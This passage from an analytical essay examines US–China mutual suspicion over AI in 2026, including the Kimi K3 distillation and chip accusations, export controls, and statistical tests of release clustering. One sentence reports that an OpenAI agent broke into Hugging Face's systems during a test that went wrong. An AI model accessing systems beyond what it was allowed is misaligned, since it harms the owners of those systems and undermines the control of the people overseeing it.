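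Spending on computing also looks low for a national race. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion for 2026, an average of roughly $163 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. The comparison overstates the difference in ambition, because export controls would limit Chinese spending even if the leadership were desperate to catch up. But Chan says that Chinese startups are short of capital as well as chips. A state racing to superintelligence could supply the capital fairly easily.

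### What the state can order companies to do

Beijing's power over AI companies became much more visible in 2026. The best example is Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that by early May the Chinese government was trying to block the purchase. In October Peng described Manus as independent again. It had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office.

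In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that top Chinese AI companies would need government approval to accept American capital. No Chinese official confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

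In July China's Ministry of Commerce began consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of model weights, the trained parameters that make an open-weight model usable, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*. Companies reportedly answered that tighter controls could slow innovation and lose them customers abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

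On 16 October two Chinese ministries published draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters, to a list of exports that the state bans or restricts. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says the outright bans would cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defense or core government work. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts clearer restrictions for Chinese AI companies that expand overseas. But foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet, because the draft leaves out access through programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). That exception protects the companies' foreign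 sales, though it's not known whether their objections led to it. A USCC bulletin of 10 November still described the rules as proposed.

The Chinese state can command companies in the sense that it can stop a sale, withhold permission and probably keep people from leaving the country. There is much less evidence that it tells them what to research, which models to build or when to release them. Beijing could have a strong veto and still leave companies to compete over everything else.

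The American government used a similar power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models over concerns that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A week later the department exempted certain trusted partners. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the episode. Few Americans would say that Washington runs American AI as one project, since they know how often the companies and the government disagree, but an analyst in Beijing could cite the episode as proof that it does.

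Each Chinese intervention is also weaker evidence of a single project than it may seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a project. A government with one would block the sale of Manus 90 percent of the time, and a government that only wanted to keep valuable technology at home would block it 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a block should raise the analyst's estimate to about 14 percent.

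The Manus case, the limits on American capital, the July consultations and the October draft could all follow from one policy of keeping technology in China, and the consultations were probably a step toward the draft. An analyst who has learned of that policy from Manus should already expect the other three events. Applying the same adjustment for each of the four would raise the estimate to 36 percent, but it would repeat the mistake the KGB could have made by counting answers separately when ten stations answered the same question about parking lots.

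### Whether there is one project

A single project to reach superhuman AI first should leave some traces. The table compares what it would probably involve with what is publicly known.

| If there were one project | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The best researchers would work together | Chinese laboratories compete, and a former core engineer on Tencent's main models was raising money for a new startup in October 2026 (Peng) |
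| The state would reserve scarce chips for one effort | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others each train their own models |
| The state would pay for the largest training runs | DeepSeek was raising money in a round backed by Tencent, and Kuaishou planned a stock market listing for its video model business (Peng) |
| The leading companies would keep their best methods secret | Many release open-weight models with detailed technical reports (Chan), though the October draft could limit this |

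New competitors also keep arriving. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own large language models. It compares this to Apple, the video game maker Epic Games and the food delivery company DoorDash doing the same. A planner trying to make the most of scarce chips would be unlikely to want companies like these training separate models.

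The evidence against a single project is fairly good, but it may not rule out a secret one. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, hid behind a civilian drug industry, and American analysts missed most of the Soviet weapons sites for years. China's armed forces and security agencies certainly do AI research that outsiders can't see. A secret program could exist alongside the commercial companies, and their open competition would reveal very little about it.

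China could quite possibly hide a small program, but hiding one that could win the race would be harder. A winning program would need a huge number of advanced chips, which China has struggled to buy or make, and many researchers, whose absence from companies and conferences people would notice. A small program would be unlikely to beat Alibaba, let alone OpenAI. The claim that China is running one project to reach superhuman AI first is therefore the least supported of the four, although nobody outside the leadership can rule it out.

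Chinese AI could progress quickly even without a single national project. American companies got ahead without one, and competition may push Chinese companies just as hard. Whether a single project exists matters more for decisions that depend on who is in charge. If one leadership were directing everything, a company's release would be a message from Beijing. If the companies compete under a government with a strong veto, most releases are commercial decisions. Beijing could still enforce an agreement to limit dangerous models, at least among the large companies.

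If the final version of the October rules limits the export of weights more tightly than the draft, that would fit an effort to protect Chinese industry as well as preparation for a national project. Ministries assigning chips among the laboratories or ordering their researchers to work together would be much stronger evidence of a national project.

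## How Washington and Beijing read each other over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a far stronger model than the one it had released an hour after DeepSeek's R1. American officials accused the company of stealing American technology, and Chinese officials accused the Americans of trying to hold China back. Both sides had some evidence, but neither paid much attention to the arguments within the other.

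### The release and the accusations

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it would publish all of them, making K3 the largest open-weight model so far. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) dates the launch to 17 July, while a Moonshot employee gave 15 July. Either way, K3 came out around the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Moonshot had a booth and President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for the prevention of "new historical injustice in AI."

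Kimi K3 was close to the best American models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind only those companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that people had thought the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, but the gap was now closer to "a matter of weeks."

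Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and American officials began to respond before it did. On 20 July Axios reported that they were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

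On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" and switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," probably for training. American companies may not sell the GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to Chinese companies. Kratsios accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post.

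Jacob Helberg, who had said in 2024 that China was racing toward AGI and was now an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property."

### How good the evidence was

Several AI researchers replied that Kratsios had not justified the claim about distillation. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), they call the accusations "political" and "reckless" and point out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output. The South China Morning Post, which published the article, belongs to Alibaba, which had its own interest in the dispute. The copyright objection is about the word "theft," since a company can break terms of service without infringing copyright.

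Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a better argument when he joked that Moonshot must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" after Fable 5 became public on 1 July. Nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks, so Moonshot cannot have built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. But developers often add examples from other models in the last stage of training, which can be short. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers in that stage and answers from older Claude models before it.

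Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wanted the government to discourage the use of Chinese models, yet he also wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation or anything like that." This is useful evidence because it would have suited him to say the opposite, although a strong rival also makes a better case for restrictions than a copy does.

The accusation about chips is harder to judge. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Moonshot has not disclosed what it used for training, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment in July. The accusation became more believable in November, when The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had given up a deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center because of a new American rule.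 The deal shows that the company was trying to use such chips abroad, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot had trained K3 on them in Thailand.

Kratsios had also conflated buying the servers with using someone else's chips over the internet. Buying them would have broken the sales ban, but remote use was less clearly illegal, since the government wrote the November rule to stop it.

In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement." By their account, the companies had taken billions of tokens, pieces of text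 about as long as a short word, in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

Those numbers don't establish how much the companies depended on distillation. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so most of the training text must have come from elsewhere. But a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a great deal about how to reason, and the agencies wrote that the companies wanted that kind of material. In their summary, the agencies are fairly specific about DeepSeek but say only that Moonshot took part.

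### What each side said

Chinese state media had started criticizing the American response before Kratsios posted anything. China Daily's editorial of 20 July, *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to protect them from competition, and called this "regulatory capture" in the guise of national security. After Kratsios's post, Chinese officials, state media and policy commentators described the scrutiny of K3 as part of a wider effort to contain China's rise in open-weight AI (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*). China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory in similar terms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

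| | Americans on the Chinese | Chinese on the Americans |
|---|---|---|
| What they are doing | Helberg: a "heist" | Commerce Ministry: smearing a normal industry practice as an attack |
| Who is responsible | NSA, CISA and FBI: six companies, "Likely with Chinese government awareness" | China Daily: "a handful of corporations and the US government" at the top of one pyramid |
| What is at stake | NSA, CISA and FBI: American technological leadership | Commerce Ministry: "technological hegemony" and a monopoly over computing power |
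| What may follow | Bessent: sanctions | Commerce Ministry: "resolute countermeasures" |

The Chinese statements attribute more coordination to the other side than the American ones do. Kratsios and Helberg accused a company. Fedasiuk's title made China the subject, but he was measuring the gap between the two countries' best models, which can exist without a plan.

The agencies came closest to blaming the Chinese state, but they attributed only awareness to it, which is weak evidence that it directs the distillation. OpenAI and David Sacks had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, so any government that followed the news knew about the issue after that. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing directs the distillation, and an 80 percent chance that it would be aware of it even if it didn't. Beijing would certainly be aware of distillation it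 directed, so the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and confirmed awareness would raise the estimate only to about 12 percent. The agencies called awareness only likely, so the rise should be smaller.

Six companies doing the same thing is also poor evidence of a common plan, because each was competing with the other five and would save time and money by copying from the strongest American models.

### Moonshot's reasons for giving K3 away

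If Beijing can stop technology from leaving China, an American could reasonably ask why Xi would allow a company to give away its best model. One answer is that he wanted Chinese models to spread around the world, which fits his speech in Shanghai. The Chinese press encouraged this idea. An editorial from the state-run Global Times, reprinted by People's Daily as *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), described K3 as proof of a "Chinese approach" unlike the West's "more closed pathways."

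But state media would celebrate a successful Chinese model no matter who planned its release. The government also had no settled policy. In the same month that Xi praised sharing, the Commerce Ministry was consulting companies about restricting foreign downloads of model weights. The officials who wanted tighter control may not have had a rule ready when Moonshot published K3 on 27 July.

Moonshot also had good commercial reasons to publish K3's weights. It did not have enough computing power to serve its customers, and three days after the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company use capacity that others have paid for, because firms such as Databricks can then run the model for their own customers. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access to K3, and wide use makes the company better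 known. Moonshot was also considering a stock market listing.

The price also fits this explanation. China Daily gives it as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a third to a fifth of what comparable American models cost. But K3 was more expensive than other Chinese models, and a state subsidizing a model to flood foreign markets would probably have priced it lower.

Chan added that American export controls make open weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories by limiting their computing power, though he did not think the controls explained everything. Insofar as they matter, some of what looked like Chinese strategy was a response to American policy, the kind of cause that leaders overlook under Jervis's Hypothesis 11.

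American companies have also published weights without anyone suspecting their government. Meta helped popularize the practice with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models while keeping their best ones private. The American startup Thinking Machines released its first model, also open-weight, on 15 July 2026. If Xian's date for K3 is right, K3 came out the same day. An analyst in Beijing could have taken the American release for a reply to K3, as some Americans took R1 for a reply to Stargate.

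### What the idea of a containment campaign leaves out

Chinese officials were right that the United States restricts their companies. It has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, under presidents of both parties, to stay ahead. The events of that July also look suspicious from Beijing. By 20 July an OpenAI executive had publicly asked for action against Chinese models. According to China Daily, Ball suggested using informal pressure instead of a ban to "create large amounts of regulatory risk". Within days Bessent, Helberg and Kratsios, in whose office Ball had worked in 2025, had all spoken against the Chinese companies, and seven weeks later three agencies issued a formal warning.

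Dismissing all of this as coincidence would be underattribution, but the officials' statements are not independent signs of a plan. The officials were all reacting to the same model in the same week, and Helberg was repeating what Kratsios had said. Officials had also been considering such measures well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American dealings with them without a government license. Ball and the officials probably shared a view common in Washington, and they could have reached it without being instructed to.

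The Entity List proposal is good evidence that the US government does not act as a single actor set on containing China by every available means. In June 2026, a month before K3, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

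American business was divided too. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, sided against the leading American laboratories, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open source competition."

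ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a republished commentary, mentions that an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face used a model from Zhipu as part of its defense. By September, American agencies were accusing Zhipu of attacking American companies' models.

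China Daily quoted Sacks's attack on the laboratories with approval, so its editorial writers knew that an adviser to Trump opposed what OpenAI's executive wanted. They still described the companies and the government as standing together at the top of the AI industry. They may have meant that the two had a shared interest rather than a joint plan, and the United States does have an interest in its companies staying ahead. But a Chinese official could not have predicted from a shared interest what the Americans would do next, which the Americans did not know themselves.

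The Chinese government's responses also differed in tone. On 9 September, the day the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, asked the United States not to make unfounded accusations, and called for the two countries to cooperate more on AI (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The difference may only reflect the usual jobs of a diplomat and a trade official. An American analyst could suspect that the ministries had agreed for one to act friendly and the other angry, but that is no more likely.

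### What the United States decided

The argument over K3 became part of a larger one over Nvidia's chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to restrict China's access to them, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought that selling American technology to China would make Chinese companies depend on it. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026) summarizes both positions. Both men were looking for an advantage over China, as a Chinese official might point out, but a company like Moonshot could buy chips under Lutnick's policy and not under Bessent's.

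Trump had approved limits on chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled, according to people who spoke to Caputo and Curi (2026) for *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, finally announced a rule, which its press release described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

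Outsiders usually see only the finished policy, as Jervis noted. This time the losing side announced the bargaining in the press release.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal the same week.

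19 November was also the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. To Beijing, the timing could look like deliberate pressure before a summit, and Treasury and National Security Council officials may have intended it that way. But if the reports about Lutnick are right, the rule would have come out earlier had he not held it up. Hours after the announcement, Trump told reporters that acting against China could cause "a blow-up." *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he understands "both sides" and will make a decision, although his government had just made one. If Trump had been using the rule to put pressure on Xi, he is unlikely to have played it down on his way to the meeting.

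On 23 November the bureau filed another rule, which added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to forbidden users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the bureau did not say any diversion had taken place. Moonshot was not among the seven firms, and neither of the November rules banned Chinese models. The September advisory was the clearest match for a measure Axios had listed in July.

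### The request about cryptography

A better example of American companies and government working together came in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

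OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on 5 December. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Chinese officials have reason to take this seriously. Two competitors spoke together, and they had shared their discoveries with an agency that both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Chinese officials will also remember that in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed that it was collecting data from American internet companies under secret orders, so an analyst in Beijing would have been wrong to assume that such companies never cooperate with American intelligence.

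Still, if the agency controlled the companies, it would not have needed to ask them, and the request would have been less likely to reach a newspaper. In public, the companies compromised by limiting who could see the findings. They may have agreed to more in private, which their joint public statement would not necessarily mention. Even then, cooperation on one dangerous subject would be weak evidence that the government and the laboratories had jointly planned the response to K3, or that OpenAI's wishes decide what the Commerce Department does.

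The sensible response for a Chinese official in charge of protecting state communications is to replace the vulnerable codes without first settling any of this. The weaknesses are dangerous if the National Security Agency knows about them, however it found out. The official would go wrong only by inferring a general American plan from that danger.

### Suspicion of American caution

American arguments for caution about AI also look strategic from Beijing. China Daily noted that the leading laboratories had argued for years that their models were too dangerous to release openly, and it treated this argument as an excuse for keeping out competitors. Xi's remarks in Shanghai were also about who gets access to AI. Neither was responding to a proposal to slow AI development, but such a proposal from an American company would probably meet the same suspicion. Many Soviet officials thought Nixon's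 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick, even though he had closed the weapons laboratories.

The suspicion would have some basis. If the United States paused cryptography research after its own companies had found the weaknesses, it would keep what they had learned while other countries were asked to stop before finding them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December against slowing the research, partly because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Chinese officials could accept that argument without believing anyone in Washington was acting in bad faith.

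Some people on both sides want to talk. The commentary on K3 that ChinaTechNews republished warned that a crackdown on Chinese models would undo "delicate and necessary progress" in discussions of AI safety with Beijing. In Washington, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). They were still competing for Trump's support in September, so a Chinese negotiator would have found no settled American position on safety that month.

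## Whether analysts read coordination into rival AI announcements as a rule

Some commentators saw a plan behind the Chinese model releases of January 2025, and Chinese officials saw one behind the American reaction to Kimi K3. These examples show that people sometimes read coordination into a rival's AI announcements, but nobody appears to have measured how often. The available evidence suggests that published writing usually attributes a burst of releases to competition between companies, whichever country they come from. Suspicions of a government plan concentrate on a few events that alarmed people. Intelligence agencies may judge rivals differently in private, as the KGB did.

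### What researchers have counted

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the largest count among several studies of how people write about AI as a race. It covers 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It counts a "competition" frame wherever words such as "arms race," "Sputnik," "battle" or "rivalry" appear within 20 characters of the mention. This frame appeared 1,702 times, equal to about 1.4 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 percent of those articles used none of the study's four frames, the other three being killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

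The search covered language about rivalry and could not distinguish claims about Beijing's plans from stories about Google competing with Amazon. Google was the organization mentioned most in articles that used the competition frame. The count also ends two years before ChatGPT's release. An earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes*, covered about 4,000 articles from three outlets and found that the frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Both studies are now dated, and neither measured claims of coordination.

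In the 2021 figures, PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for paying customers, accounted for 380 uses of the competition frame, more than any newspaper or magazine. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, added 99 and 30. The three services made up about 30 percent of the total, so much of the race talk came from organizations describing themselves.

Work on Congress is more recent but less quantitative. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach describes how participants dismissed some ways of regulating AI as infeasible or even anti-American. The study is a close reading of themes, so it reports no rates.

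Race talk has since become common in both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 hearing at which Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell made nearly the same point about beating China. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China." Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) called the remark routine and reported that another Republican, Blake Moore, worried that the words were losing their impact.

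Such language makes China sound like a single competitor, but people can use it without believing there is a plan, just as they can say that Germany makes good cars without imagining that one factory makes them all. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further in January 2025 when he attributed a private company's product to the party by speaking of "CCP models such as DeepSeek" (The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*). Nobody seems to have counted how often members of Congress do this.

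There is even less on Chinese writing about the United States. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements from both countries, mostly on safety and cooperation. It does not aim to be comprehensive, and it leaves competition between the two countries for later work. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and report that critics think the idea exaggerates China's abilities. That criticism is about China's strength, which an analyst could overestimate while still understanding that Chinese companies compete with each other.

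### American companies that release on the same day

American laboratories often release models within a day of each other, which allows a comparison. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two open-weight models.

The closest pair of announcements came on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ropek's *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (2026). OODAloop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* called the launches "synchronized" and said OpenAI had timed its announcement to match Anthropic's. An article by aivancity, a French school for AI, opens by calling the timing "too perfect to be a coincidence."

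The columnist in The Independent wrote almost the same thing about R1 and Trump's inauguration but drew a different conclusion, and went on to discuss what China's leaders must have known. For the American pair, aivancity discussed the competition between the two companies, and OODAloop mentioned that they were about to run rival Super Bowl advertisements and that their executives had been insulting each other. Writers in both cases saw deliberate timing, but they looked for whoever chose the date in a government for R1 and in a company for the American pair.

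September 2026 is a harder test, because the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had just made a public agreement that analysts could cite as evidence of a joint plan. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two cheaper versions of GPT-6 within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, took the timing as a sign of "heated rivalry" and saw the releases as in tension with the agreement. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, had the same reaction, under the line "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." A week later, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came out a day apart, and Last Week in AI (2026),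 in *Last Week in AI #345*, again described a race.

Some of these writers would probably have been more suspicious if two Chinese chief executives had announced a common policy and then released models on the same afternoon. But commentators usually explain clusters of Chinese announcements by competition too. Western coverage of the rush before Lunar New Year in 2026 focused mainly on companies competing for holiday customers. The suspicion in January 2025 followed a release that shocked investors and fell on a symbolic date. This fits Bertram Malle's finding that people blame character or motive more readily when someone else's action is unwelcome, although a handful of episodes can't confirm it.

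Chinese technology coverage gives little support to the idea that foreign observers always read a plan into rival AI announcements. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between 1 and 3 September 2026. 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时* (roughly, "Models are out of date on the day they launch") presented the releases as rivals overtaking each other, in one case after five hours. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，"模型疲劳"问题凸显* (2026) relayed two explanations from the American broadcaster CNBC. Altman thought the clustering was partly due to everyone returning from summer holidays, and a business school professor thought the companies were competing for customers' budgets. Because it relayed an American report, the IT之家 article is weak evidence of what Chinese writers would conclude themselves.

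China Daily's editorial on Kimi K3, which put American companies and the US government at the top of one pyramid, was a political argument in a state newspaper. The American writers who saw a plan behind R1 were also mostly arguing about policy or national power. Whether writers see coordination may depend more on the kind of piece they are writing than on their nationality, but testing that would require counting examples.

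### How much the releases bunch together

Clarke could compare the flying bombs with pure chance. Model releases need a second comparison, because companies watch one another and bombs don't.

新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) gives totals for flagship model releases from 1 January to 22 September 2026. Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, while ten Chinese companies released at least 28. Four Chinese companies released flagships in the week before Lunar New Year, and four did so between 20 and 24 April.

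Anthropic's eight releases and OpenAI's six make 48 possible pairs. If each company chose weekdays at random, each pair would have a 1 in 189 chance of falling on the same day, so the expected number of same-day pairs is about 0.25. The Chinese companies' 28 releases over 38 weeks average 0.74 a week. The Poisson formula gives a 0.7 percent chance of four or more in a given week, so the expected number of such weeks in the period is about 0.26.

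| | Anthropic and OpenAI | Ten Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of cluster | Both release on the same day | Four or more releases in a week |
| Expected by chance | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Happened at least | 2 times | 2 times |

Releases in both countries cluster well beyond what chance would produce, so someone who says a cluster is no coincidence will often be right. But competition and shared holidays produce clusters just as a government plan would, so clustering alone does little to distinguish between these explanations. The American column shows roughly how much clustering to expect where hardly anyone suspects a government of arranging the dates.

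The figures are rough. 新智元's six OpenAI flagships may not include GPT-5.3-Codex or the cheaper versions of GPT-6. Doubling OpenAI's total to allow for this raises the expected number of same-day pairs to about 0.5, still below two. The two kinds of cluster also differ, and 新智元 chose the Chinese weeks because they were crowded. The comparison is too weak to establish that Chinese and American releases bunch to the same degree, but there is no sign in it that the Chinese releases need an additional explanation.

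### Who gains from a united rival

Chinese state media make separate companies look like one national effort. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek opened a test version of its V4-Flash model to developers, MiniMax launched a video model, H3, and ByteDance released another, Seedance 2.5. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), published in the Global Times, described all three as "a period of concentrated breakthroughs."

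The article quotes Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, as saying that the concentrated release of these achievements "is no coincidence." An American analyst could easily quote that line out of context as an admission of coordination. Hu went on to attribute the releases to years of accumulated work, a large market, a strong industrial system and national programs that make AI cheaper to adopt. None of these factors requires anyone to have arranged for three companies to launch on the same Friday, and two of them were launching competing products. Foreign readers who rely on state media will miss most of the competition within China.

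In the United States, those who gain from talk of an AI race are mainly companies seeking contracts or lighter regulation, and officials seeking budgets. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the most detailed account. Scale AI, which prepares training data and won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement after Trump's 2025 inauguration telling him that America had to win "the AI War." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, using it to support every proposal it made. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the use of arms-race arguments against regulation back to the mid-2010s.

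Most of these claims are about a race, but some describe a united rival. According to Transformer, which cites The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." In 2026 Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, described Chinese propaganda as a "co-ordinated push" to turn Americans against data centers. Foreign influence campaigns do exist, so his claim isn't absurd, but people who live near data centers have their own reasons to object.

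The Transformer article has interests behind it too. Its author is writing a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent critics of the race story. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded several of the groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

People may claim that rival announcements are coordinated because they are biased toward seeing coordination or because they have an incentive to claim it. A biased analyst believes in the plan and would report it even if the report were unwelcome, while someone with an incentive might know the claim is false or might never have considered whether it is true. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether people's views of China follow their interests, and to some extent they do. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided, while companies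 that sell AI to the military stress the Chinese threat. But people who are worried about China may also choose to work for defense companies, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone were sincere.

Private records are better evidence of what people believe than public statements, because people have less reason to posture in them. Angleton believed his own theory and damaged his agency by acting on it. Some Soviet officials who warned of secret American biological weapons probably did not believe the warnings. Honest mistakes and insincere claims need different remedies. Teaching analysts about randomness would do nothing about an executive making a sales pitch, though it might help the official who hears it. Incentives can also lead to honest mistakes, since an official who hears about a Chinese national project from five people who each want a contract may sincerely come to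 believe in it.

### Comparing the earlier cases

The earlier cases differ in how unusual the event would have been without a plan, whether there was evidence from insiders, and who gained from the suspicion.

| Suspicion | How unusual without a plan | Evidence from insiders | Who could gain | Result |
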